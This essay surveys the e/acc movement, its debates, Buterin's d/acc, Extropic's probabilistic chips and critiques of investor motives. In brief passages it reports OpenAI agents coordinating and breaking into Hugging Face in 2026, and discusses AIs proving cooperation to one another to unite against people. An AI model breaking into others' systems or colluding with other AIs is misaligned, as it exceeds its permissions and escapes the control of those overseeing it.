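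The third post, from 10 March 2023, rewrites a speech from the film *Good Will Hunting* in which the hero humiliates a student for parroting whatever he read last. In the post, the student becomes a first-year software engineer who got his fear of AI from LessWrong, "Yud probably", and who will believe in "utopian post-scarcity" next week after reading some e/acc tweets. The post mocks both camps, but in a way it raised e/acc's standing, because it presented a movement less than a year old as the obvious alternative to Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI for two decades.

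### Taking it back as a joke

The half-joking tone also protects the people who use it. A supporter can tell anyone offended by a post that it was a joke, and can send anyone who liked it to the manifesto. When Solana defended Jezos against Forbes by calling e/acc just a funny meme, Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He pointed out that memes do not write manifestos, declare people enemies or put "badges of loyalty" in their bios. One of his readers replied that groups of people who share a meme do all these things. That is true, but it does little to support Solana's defense, because the members of such a group can be asked to defend what they said.

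Andreessen's manifesto raises a similar difficulty without the jokes. Munger calls it "post-textual", meaning that its sentences convey a mood rather than an argument. He describes it as a collection of tweets and its list of patron saints as a "clout bomb", and he thinks its purpose is to draw clever students toward startups and away from effective altruism. This describes the list well but is less fair to the rest of the text. The manifesto's claims about prices, wages and energy are specific enough to be checked, and treating them all as mood lets a critic avoid doing so.

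### Patel, Hotz and the summer of 2023

In March 2023, the founders debated with Nathan Labenz and the hosts of Moment of Zen on the show. The debate drew less notice than an exchange that began in June with Andreessen's essay on AI. Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) described the essay as a 7,000-word attack on "doomers".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a long reply to Andreessen, who had argued that people will control AI because they build it. Patel answered that the people who built the Chernobyl reactor didn't want it to melt down either. He also argued that much of the danger from a Chinese lead would come from China's neglect of alignment. Andreessen could hardly accept this and still claim that AI is no more likely than a toaster to develop goals. His best answer to the Chernobyl comparison would have been that reactors exist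 and engineers can inspect them, whereas in 2023 an AI that escaped human control was hypothetical. He didn't make this argument, and he blocked Patel on Twitter.

A debate that August went better. George Hotz, a programmer known as geohot, argued with Yudkowsky and was pleased that they had found a factual question to disagree about. As he explained the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), it concerned the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Typical payoffs are:

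| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 point, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could manage to cooperate in a single round, and Hotz thinks they couldn't.

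Hotz saw the crux of the debate as whether AIs will resemble formal systems or stay "inscrutable weight matrices". If AIs could read each other's code and prove what it would do, each could agree to cooperate only with a partner that was certain to cooperate back. Hotz expects AIs to stay inscrutable and is glad of it, presumably because AIs that can't trust each other will find it harder to unite against people. E/acc's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check depends on something like this distrust. The OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026 did so without such proofs, but they were not rivals.

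### Shapira's debate, and one that Yudkowsky saw no point in

In September 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira debated Jezos, Bayeslord and several allies in an audio room on X. The recording runs almost four hours, and Jezos joined more than an hour in. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Shapira (2025) says the event helped him decide that debating AI doom was his calling. He also says Jezos has been "too chicken" to face him since.

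The topics included how far chaos limits prediction, whether better algorithms can make up for limited hardware, and the delays an AI would meet in the real world. These topics favored the accelerationists, because even a program that can redesign itself overnight needs chips that factories take time to make. But such obstacles mostly affect how soon an AI could become dangerous, and Shapira could reply that they would slow a catastrophe without preventing it.

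They also discussed a 5 percent probability of doom by GPT-5. Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate, which implied a 95 percent chance of survival. The last part of the recording is about why Shapira is "e/acc at heart".

Yudkowsky and Jezos came close to a debate in December 2023. Yudkowsky said he could debate Jezos in theory but couldn't see what about, since they seemed to agree on what would happen and disagree only on whether it was good. Mowshowitz shared this view, but his readers corrected him by quoting the *Notes*, in which Jezos and Bayeslord predict that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. One reader added that their faith in markets amounts to expecting AI to be aligned by default. Yudkowsky rejects both predictions, so he and Jezos also disagreed about what would happen. Another reader thought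 Mowshowitz had misunderstood the e/acc position despite all the time he had spent on it, and blamed the tone of the quarrel.

### Jezos against Leahy

Jezos had by then withdrawn from a debate with Hendrycks. He had also turned down Patel, whom he accused of promoting dubious cryptocurrencies, even after Patel offered to stream the debate live without a moderator. He did agree to debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, and traders on a prediction market put the chance of that debate happening at 83 percent. The two debated for more than two and a half hours in early 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode titled *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. The moderator mostly stayed out of the discussion.

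Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Jezos, whose slogans contain no exceptions, took a long time to answer but eventually agreed that some might have to be. According to *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (Mowshowitz, 2024), he also briefly conceded that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued.

Much of the argument was about extreme cases. Some physicists think that empty space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that looks stable but could collapse and destroy everything. When Jezos said that e/acc aims to maximize free energy, Leahy asked whether it should therefore want to trigger the collapse. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who sympathized somewhat with both sides, calls this bad faith, because any goal looks monstrous if someone pushes it far enough. A commenter replied that Leahy fears a superintelligence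 would do just that. The question was a fair challenge to Jezos's habit of judging civilization by a single number, though it was less fair to him because he had just admitted to having other values.

Late in the debate, Leahy made his main argument. He compared developing ever more powerful technology to rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the deadly faces, until one of them comes up. If each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just over half after 35 generations. But if developers learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 4 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether safety improves quickly enough, which neither debater tried to estimate.

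Jezos accepted that society should improve its institutions and make policy, but said it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Jezos could only say that it wasn't yet. The viewer agreed with Jezos but offered a test. If an AI trained to collect diamonds in Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, developers would probably need to slow down. OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Someone who says "not yet" should be willing to name such a test in advance, because it is easy to explain an incident away afterwards.

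Leahy left questions open too. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with him about the danger, credits Jezos with asking excellent questions, many of which have no good answers. Leahy also made a serious blunder when he used a thought experiment about a shooting to explain that every society limits competition. Even a commenter who thought Leahy was right about everything found it rude. According to Mowshowitz, Jezos handled it well at the time but later accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz found no threat or call for violence in the remark.

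He concluded that there were three versions of Jezos. The first makes reasonable claims, the second moves from those to much bolder ones, and the third is a raging troll who appears only on Twitter. Moving between claims like this is called a "motte and bailey", after a type of castle whose defenders retreat from the courtyard to a strong tower when attacked. Mowshowitz would gladly work with the first Jezos, but he saw no need to write about another such debate. The viewer's opinion on AI risk didn't change.

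### The debates of 2026

Shapira later started a podcast called Doom Debates. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (Shapira, 2026), released on 7 May, his guest, Lumpenspace, gave humanity a 30 percent chance of being superseded by superintelligence and was fine with that outcome. Lumpenspace argued that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think. Shapira replied that you can predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. Lumpenspace then imagined a mouse that reasons the same way about a human and concludes that the human will win at taking cheese.

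The reply is clever because the mouse misjudges what humans want, but that mistake doesn't make the mouse safer. Humans who have no interest in its cheese still set traps and pour concrete over its nest. The example shows that people may misjudge a superintelligence's goals, and Shapira can accept that without giving up his prediction about who would prevail.

The most watched of these events was a debate that spring between Yudkowsky and an anonymous AI director known as 47F, who paid $10,000 to take part. Shapira hosted. 47F opened by forfeiting, then repeatedly demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers, which he did. Such violence was a real concern, since somebody had recently thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. 47F also argued that nobody can make confident forecasts because the future is unpredictable. Yudkowsky replied that people can be confident a given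 lottery ticket will lose, even though they don't know which number will win. Shapira counted about 15,000 views on YouTube within days, and one viewer's verdict was "Five minutes in, already unhinged". Yudkowsky said he was willing to debate somebody else.

### Whether the style helped

The style helped e/acc get noticed. A few pseudonymous accounts with no budget got famous investors to advertise the movement on their profiles. Mowshowitz, who detests the Twitter persona, admits that it assembled a broad coalition of people who joined for very different reasons. The vocabulary also spread well beyond supporters. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* uses the movement's insult "decel" against a president whom much of the tech industry had supported.

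In a Twitter Space in March 2023, Grimes warned the founders, "You are freaking people out." She said they were causing panic at nonprofits, whose staff would then press for regulation, and that powerful people were watching. In her post about "aligned acceleration" that month, she asked how to persuade accelerationists to boost alignment research a thousandfold. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter a few weeks later, soon after GPT-4 came out. The release gave the signatories reason enough to sign, and nothing suggests that they did so because of memes.

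The columnist Ezra Klein made a broader version of the complaint that October. In a passage that Fortune quotes, he called this kind of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because treating so much of society with contempt turns people against growth. His prediction is hard to test because many other things also made people uneasy about AI. The damage is easier to see among potential allies. Mowshowitz says he is much closer to Jezos than to mainstream opinion on many questions about technology, but he still called the Twitter persona a liar and a troll. The jokes were good at recruiting people who already resented being told to slow down, but they gave everyone else a reason to stop listening before hearing the founders' better arguments.

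## Defensive accelerationism and other offshoots

On 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Vitalik Buterin published a long reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He disagreed with e/acc, but some of its supporters liked the reply. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who interviewed him about it, thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had both shared with approval.

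Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepts much of Andreessen's case. He thinks that even a decade of delay can do terrible harm, and that American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he cares about the direction of progress as well as its speed, and he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead it in the right direction. He wants to prioritize technologies that mostly help people protect themselves over those that mostly help people attack each other. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

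### Mountains, castles and four kinds of defense

Buterin's argument for defense is partly political. He argues that when attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who often ends up ruling them, and that easier defense allows them more freedom. He thinks Switzerland's mountains helped it keep its referendums and powerful local governments, and he contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppe, where conquest was easy.

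Buterin (2025), in the follow-up essay *d/acc*, specifically excluded technologies like castles, which were excellent for defense but also let lords dominate the peasants around them. To fit d/acc, a technology therefore has to favor defense, and people must be able to use it without giving more power to whoever is in charge.

Vitalik Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four kinds. One is physical defense, which includes infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. Starlink is an awkward example because it is arguably neither defensive nor decentralized. Ukrainian forces also used it to fly attack drones, and in 2022 Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused to switch it on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

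Biological defense is more convincing. Buterin wants buildings to filter their air well enough that most airborne diseases have difficulty spreading. To use invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If filters halve that and masks cut the rest by 30 percent, the number falls to 0.875. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 cases would shrink to about 260 per round, whereas with filters alone they would grow to about 9,300. Together, the two measures can shrink an outbreak even if neither is perfect, without anyone being forced to stay at home.

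Cyber defense deals with attacks, such as hacking, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing anything else. Many passports contain a digital signature from the government, which people could use in such a proof to show a website that they are citizens of Portugal, say, without revealing which citizens they are. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting anyone's name.

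Information defense covers harder cases, like misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. It favors notes approved by people across the political spectrum, so a note with fifty supporters on each side can rank above one with a thousand supporters on only one side.

### Bostrom's differential technological development

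Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of an idea they already had. Nick Bostrom had proposed it in 2002 as "differential technological development". He reasoned that people probably can't prevent a profitable technology forever, but they can influence which technologies arrive first. His example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could build weapons. The order can matter a lot even if everything gets invented eventually. For example, a vaccine developed a year before an engineered virus, rather than a year after, could prevent an epidemic instead of only helping the survivors.

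Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. Buterin wrote little about slowing anything in his first essay, which may be why Andreessen could share it.

They also differ in emphasis on who should be in control. In a thought experiment in a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined a future in which almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, and described a surveillance system that might prevent it. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that constantly uploaded video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin quotes this as an extreme case of seeking safety through central control, and objects that the center is often the source of the danger.

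### When there is no time to build defenses

Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't enough time to refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work.

His optimism about defense relies heavily on past successes. He observes that one version of a civilization's technology often causes problems that the next version fixes, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. He stresses that people had to fix these deliberately, through treaties and public funding, and that no "techno-capital machine" did it for them. But people had years to notice the damage and respond, and an AI catastrophe might not allow that much time.

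Many technologies can be used for both attack and defense. Buterin acknowledges that some cases are unclear, and AI itself may be one of them. A program that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a thief break in. In biology, some scientists make viruses more dangerous to prepare for pandemics, and Buterin thinks this kind of research may have caused Covid. Air filters are much harder to use for harm. D/acc offers clear guidance on filters and vaccines, but less on which AI systems to build.

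In his 2025 essay, Buterin asked what regulation he would support if AI were very dangerous and only about five years away. He was wary of rules tied to current technology. A California bill had targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, and then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent one for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

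He therefore prefers legal liability, as Verdon does, but he would place it first on an AI system's users rather than its deployers, because users decide what to do with it. He would also include deployers and developers, who can better afford to pay. Most unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. Under this rule, Hugging Face would also have been liable if the OpenAI agents that broke into it in 2026 had used its machines to cause a catastrophe. This would give every company a strong reason to secure its computers, though it seems harsh on the victims of a break-in that nobody could have prevented.

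If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer laptops. The hardware would stop unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so a government couldn't keep its own running while everyone else's stopped. Buterin considers this a stopgap, since he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. energys@Brenda (2026) reported in *Vitalik* that in March 2026 he recommended this approach over Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centers.

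### Buterin and Verdon in 2026

That same week, Buterin debated Verdon for an hour and 38 minutes on the podcast of a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lists the hosts as Eddy Lazzarin, the arm's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. Lazzarin may not have been a neutral choice, since a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the page for the episode's April rerun, also lists him as a speaker in *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

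The hosts asked whether anyone can steer acceleration. About 21 minutes of the discussion were about thermodynamics and entropy, and only eight were about whether AI should slow down. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. To him, a four-year delay would be worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, though he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

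Buterin's doubt weakens his case for a pause more than his case for defense, because a pause works only if all the leading developers stop, while a city can filter the air in its schools on its own.

His preference for a four-year delay over a four-hundred-year one is easy to defend with the earlier break-even calculation. If AI would end all deaths from the day it arrived, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost while waiting. If AI would save a million lives a year, a cut of 0.05 points would be enough. Everyone now alive would die before a four-hundred-year delay ended, so only someone who gave great weight to future generations could accept it.

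Buterin also complained that some people in American cities build advanced technology while others nearby are homeless, which he called "extremely imbalanced acceleration". He said that computing power alone can't speed up progress that involves people and respects their circumstances. Verdon measures progress by energy use, which doesn't reflect this imbalance because a city's total energy use doesn't show who benefits.

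Buterin and Verdon both worried about concentrated power but disagreed about the remedy. According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, which relays a report by the news outlet ChainCatcher, Buterin argued for defensive, decentralized infrastructure, and Verdon answered that broad technological acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly.

Verdon's remedy works only if lagging companies speed up more than the leader, because speeding everyone up equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Buterin had evidence from Ethereum that markets don't reliably spread power by themselves. More than 70 percent of Ethereum's network once ran on a single program, Prysm, so a bug in that program could have done great damage. Prysm's share fell below 45 percent only because people deliberately encouraged alternatives. Buterin fears that doing the same with superintelligent AI would be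 much harder, because the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead before anyone could respond.

They spent another 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. Both favor open technology, but Buterin is more willing to set limits. In 2023 he wondered whether people might accept a ban on extremely advanced AI research if governments also required developers to publish the models that remained legal.

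He had asked his followers that year whether they would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran nine small polls, covering three possible monopolists on each of three platforms, and a majority chose delay in every poll. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but many of them presumably like technology and distrust governments, so the result is awkward for e/acc, which usually presents delay as the worst outcome.

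### Who decides what counts as defense

Anyone who shares e/acc's distrust of hierarchies will ask who gets to label a technology offensive. For example, an official with that power could call open AI models dangerous and protect the companies that sell closed ones. Buterin has the same fear, and in 2023 he complained about plans to save the world that give a few people "extreme and opaque power".

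His answer is mostly to subsidize defense instead of banning offense, and to let many people decide where the money goes. He helped design a method called deep funding, in which jurors compare two projects and judge which contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the method combines the models to best match the jurors' answers. He thinks people are better at making such comparisons than at answering abstract questions about a project's value to humanity. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

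This spreads out the power to give money, but the pause button would still give a few bodies great power. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each body independently had a 1 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3 percent a year. Requiring only two signatures would lower it to about 0.03 percent, but stopping a dangerous AI would then take two refusals instead of one. E/acc's objection is strongest here, and Buterin can reply only that a brief shutdown does less harm than a catastrophe.

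### Money, programs and results

Much of the work Buterin calls d/acc is older than the name. CryptoRelief and Balvi, for example, both started in 2021 with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. CryptoRelief supports medical research in India. Balvi has paid for air-quality monitoring, vaccine projects, research on ultraviolet light against airborne germs, and a system for detecting early signs of epidemics in public data. Balvi requires everything it funds to be open source.

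Other people adopted the label after the essay. Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies, ran a "def/acc" program, which 80,000 Hours publicized. The program paid participants a stipend for 12 weeks and gave the firm an option to invest $250,000. Those terms show that an investor thought defense could be profitable, whereas Buterin expects many defensive projects to need donations.

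In November 2024, Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, devoted a full day to d/acc. Buterin (2024) introduced the program, which ran from biological defense to neurotechnology, in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*. Robin Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado joined him for the closing panel. Buterin was pleased that people from very different fields took an interest in each other's work. There is also a d/acc podcast, In The Clouds, and a small research group that studies the philosophy critically.

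In his review of d/acc's first year, Buterin pointed to progress on open-source vaccines, more interest in healthy indoor air, the continued success of Community Notes and a breakout year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Not much of this was due to d/acc. Twitter began testing the forerunner of Community Notes in 2021, and the 2024 American election would have drawn people to prediction markets anyway. So far d/acc seems to have brought together people already doing this work more than it has produced new technology.

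### EU/acc and other tags

Buterin noticed that some accounts call themselves d/acc but reject its emphasis on defense, describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Other variants were less developed than d/acc. Grimes's "aligned acceleration" seems to have remained a slogan, and bio/acc, which calls for faster biotechnology, is mostly a label people put in their profiles.

EU/acc had a more practical aim. European entrepreneurs, including Pieter Levels and Andreas Klinger, promoted it in 2024 because they thought regulation and fragmented national laws were holding back the continent's startups. Klinger also helped launch EU Inc, a campaign for a single type of company that founders could register once and use throughout the European Union. Former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta had already recommended a common European business code in a report that April. EU Inc gave EU/acc a specific law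 to campaign for, which people could support without taking a position on thermodynamics or the future of humanity.

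## Venture capital and the charge that e/acc serves investors

The entrepreneurs behind EU/acc said openly that they wanted better conditions for startups. Critics suspect that e/acc's wealthy American supporters want much the same for their own investments but present it as a duty to civilization. This suspicion is easier to judge if we know who supported the movement, how strongly, and what financial ties connected them.

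### Who used the label and who only praised it

The journalist Ali Breland reported in Mother Jones (2024) that Garry Tan and Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive notorious for sharply raising the price of a medicine, both added "e/acc" to their display names. Tan's incubator, Y Combinator, had invested in dozens of AI companies since the start of 2023. Tan also helped promote the movement by co-hosting an e/acc panel in September 2023, where Jezos, still anonymous, appeared on a screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar.

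Whether Andreessen used the tag is less certain. Breland describes him praising e/acc on podcasts as a "practical expression of how the world actually works" but mentions only Tan and Shkreli as examples of people who used it. Mindplex (2024) says Andreessen, too, marked his support in his Twitter bio. The tag hardly matters in his case, because he put Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of his list of patron saints, which is a much stronger endorsement.

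Other investors praised e/acc without necessarily adopting the label. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and now runs a venture firm, introduced Verdon to his podcast audience as a pioneer of "an important movement that resonates with us" in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Lonsdale hoped e/acc would bring a cultural renaissance in the West, followed by a technological one.

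Andreessen's firm, a16z, promoted his manifesto within days. *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), published on 21 October, presented it as a challenge to pessimism about technology. A legal notice on the same page attributes such views to the individuals who express them and not to the firm. Investment firms attach such notices to almost everything, and a16z was still reposting the manifesto in 2026.

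Tan's panel, Andreessen's manifesto and the first funding announcement from Verdon's company all date from the second half of 2023, more than a year after e/acc got its name. The timing fits an economic explanation. Asparouhova observes in The New Atlantis that venture funding had crashed from its 2022 peak and that the industry badly needed AI to lift its spirits. She uses this to explain why some technologists might enjoy being important enough to regulate, but it would equally explain why investors liked a philosophy that treated AI as the most important thing in the world.

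### The investors in Extropic

Verdon founded Extropic in 2022, the year e/acc began. On 4 December 2023, three days after Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos, Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round, an early investment in a startup. Steve Jang's firm Kindred Ventures led the round.

Several of the individual investors had ties to the movement, including Tan and Chris Prucha, the Notion co-founder, whom Asparouhova lists among the technology figures interested in e/acc. Balaji Srinivasan, whom Verdon and Bayeslord had credited with the idea of competing small states, also invested, as did Tobias Lütke, the Shopify chief executive who admired Andreessen's manifesto. Founders of the AI companies Cohere, Perplexity and Replit also put in money. The named backers do not include Andreessen or a16z, although the list is incomplete.

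The overlap gave some of e/acc's promoters a financial interest in its founder's success. It isn't clear whether Tan had already invested in Extropic, or knew who Jezos was, when he co-hosted the panel. If both were true, he was promoting the founder of a company he partly owned, and his audience had no way to know it.

Extropic also borrowed the movement's language, describing the investment as a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine" and titling the announcement "Extropic assembles itself from the future". The title closely resembles Land's picture of capitalism as an invasion from the future, an image Extropic apparently expected to appeal to investors.

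### Chips that make use of noise

An ordinary chip uses energy to keep its 1s and 0s from flipping unintentionally. Extropic builds circuits called probabilistic bits, or pbits, which flicker between 1 and 0 because of thermal noise in their transistors. Users can set how often each pbit comes up 1. Extropic calls a chip made of pbits a thermodynamic sampling unit. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that a user supplies numbers that define a probability distribution and gets back samples from it, much as someone might load dice and then roll them.

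Pbits can also influence each other. In the standard model of such a network, a pbit comes up 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + Σ w·s)])

Here b is the pbit's bias, s is the current value (0 or 1) of each neighbor, and w is the strength of the connection to that neighbor. Suppose a pbit has a bias of −1 and one neighbor, with a connection of strength 3. While the neighbor is 0, the pbit comes up 1 about 27 percent of the time. When the neighbor switches to 1, this rises to 88 percent. Engineers can train the biases and connections of a large network until it mostly produces useful patterns, such as images of handwritten digits.

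This might suit AI because image generators and chatbots also choose among many plausible outputs. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI today, has to calculate the odds and then generate a random number, whereas a pbit does both at once. The formula comes from the physics of heat, but Extropic's chips could work even if e/acc's argument from thermodynamics is wrong, because the way a chip produces weighted random results has no bearing on how fast civilization should grow.

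### What Extropic had shown by late 2026

Extropic first planned to build superconducting chips, which work only at very low temperatures (Tom's Hardware, *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*). By October 2025 the company had moved to ordinary transistors. That month, *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), which Verdon co-wrote, blamed the failure of earlier probabilistic computers partly on "exotic, unscalable hardware", a description that fits superconducting chips fairly well.

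The new approach produced working chips. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates the first prototype, X0, to early 2025, and the company's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes X0 as an early test chip that users can try on a desktop research system. According to Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*, the first partners to receive a chip included leading AI laboratories, weather-modeling startups, and representatives of several governments. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that the company built dozens of the desktop systems and connected some into a cluster so that users could experiment with more than a handful of the circuits.

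The next chip, Z1, is far larger, with 269,568 pbits, each connected to sixteen others. It should use less than one watt. By summer 2026 Extropic had completed the design for manufacture and promised early access in 2027. Extropic also plans a cluster of a billion pbits, which would take about 232 cards with sixteen chips on each.

The company's most impressive figures describe hardware that nobody had yet run at that scale:

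| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Pbits produce random samples with adjustable odds | Tests of X0 chips, including versions from two factories |
| About 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on a simple image benchmark | An estimate for a proposed system |
| Over 100 times less energy than a GPU for models similar to those behind chatbots | Estimates for Z1 chips working with conventional ones |

The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports the 10,000-fold figure as the researchers' own estimate. In July 2026, IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* called the work basic research and said a commercial chip was probably years away. Extropic was bolder, telling customers that its technology "can deliver up to 10,000x greater energy efficiency than GPUs" for the right workloads.

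Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published in September, is closer to what customers need because it covers transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. It advertises the hundredfold gain at the top of the page but further down describes the research as a preliminary investigation. Extropic had not designed Z1 with transformers in mind. A single pbit gives a random answer, so this method averages many samples, and halving the random error takes four times as many samples. A conventional chip also has to do the operations that Z1 can't, which limits the savings. If 95 percent of a task used 10,000 times less energy and the rest stayed on a GPU, total energy use would fall only about twentyfold.

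Extropic released the transformer model's weights and its training recipe, so outsiders can check part of this work. The comparison with GPUs will remain uncertain until someone measures a finished Z1 on a useful task.

### Federal money

In July 2026 the US government offered to become Extropic's largest known backer. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists up to $75 million for Extropic, out of $874 million in total. In return, the Department of Commerce would receive a non-controlling minority stake. *Extropic*, a page on the funding tracker Raising.fi, shows no investment after the seed round, so the federal money could be more than five times the company's known earlier funding.

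The letter is not binding, and Extropic (2026) acknowledged that it still had to negotiate final agreements and reach project milestones. The plan includes a later chip, Z1.5, which an American factory would make. Verdon said the company was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration".

The announcement also credited the government with building up the American semiconductor industry as its "first customer and first investor". Barbrook and Cameron had made almost the same point against Silicon Valley's libertarians in 1995. Verdon can want fewer rules for AI and still accept a subsidy without being a hypocrite, and Andreessen also supports public research. But taking public money fits poorly with the idea that markets should decide which technologies succeed.

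### The argument from interest

Breland and Molly White make roughly the same case against e/acc's wealthy supporters:

1. People who invest in AI make more money when governments regulate it lightly.
2. E/acc turns this preference into a moral duty by teaching that slowing AI harms civilization.
3. E/acc therefore appeals to investors because it justifies what they already want, and its arguments matter much less.

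Breland suspects that e/acc's boosters care less about a coherent theory or the fate of humanity than about "creating a moral justification for getting ridiculously rich". His best evidence is a post in which Jezos dismissed charity as a waste because, unlike a corporation, it doesn't sustain itself and grow. "Simply invest in inspiring startups instead," Jezos advised. On his view, a rich person who invests a million dollars in a startup does more good than one who spends it on malaria nets, and the investor also gets shares that may later be worth ten million.

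Breland adds that people already know how to reduce many problems, including homelessness and deaths in childbirth. If voters and donors won't pay for the solutions now, he doubts that AI will make them willing to. He also sees little historical evidence that they would share AI's wealth fairly. His argument is a good reply to anyone who uses AI as an excuse to do nothing today. It is less convincing about the future, because new technology can make a solution so cheap that it needs much less political support. Vaccines, for example, have saved many people whose governments could never have afforded to treat them in hospital.

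He is wrong that e/acc has no measure of a better world and so must approve of whatever the industry produces. Verdon's measure is energy use, and the industry could fail by it. A better complaint is that investors rarely have to give anything up to satisfy this measure.

White asks a related question in Citation Needed: where are the billionaires who concluded from their new philosophy that their fortunes were indefensible? She applies this to effective altruists too. Their reasoning can justify taking a lucrative job at a dubious company if the employee plans to donate, and hiring people to do the housework so that the employee has more time to earn. But she grants that some of them live modestly and give away a large part of their income. Moskovitz's billions are further evidence against treating the two movements alike. Effective altruists at least ask rich people to give money away,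 even if some rich people don't.

White thinks Andreessen wanted to regain respect as much as he wanted profit. In her account, he misses a time when people admired technology founders without question. By 2023, workers in the industry were organizing, legislators had become suspicious, and a16z had damaged its reputation by investing heavily in cryptocurrency. This overlaps with Asparouhova's account of wounded pride, although Asparouhova sympathizes with the engineers and White has no sympathy for Andreessen.

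### Technological authoritarianism

In a May 2025 essay for Techdirt, Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, argues that e/acc is authoritarian, whatever its supporters' motives, because it treats the path of technology as fixed and leaves people no choice but to accept it. On that view, voters have nothing to decide, and anyone who objects is a "decel" obstructing destiny. He says Marxists who thought revolution was certain likewise sidelined debate about the means, and free-market enthusiasts who thought deregulation was certain ignored warnings of catastrophe.

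Brock goes further and calls Andreessen's manifesto fascism in digital clothing, because it glorifies speed and power and treats a self-selected elite as judges of humanity's future. The comparison is badly overstated. Fascists wanted individuals to submit to a strong state, while e/acc's founders distrust any single center of power. Contempt for critics alone also doesn't make a movement authoritarian, since it is common in democracies too.

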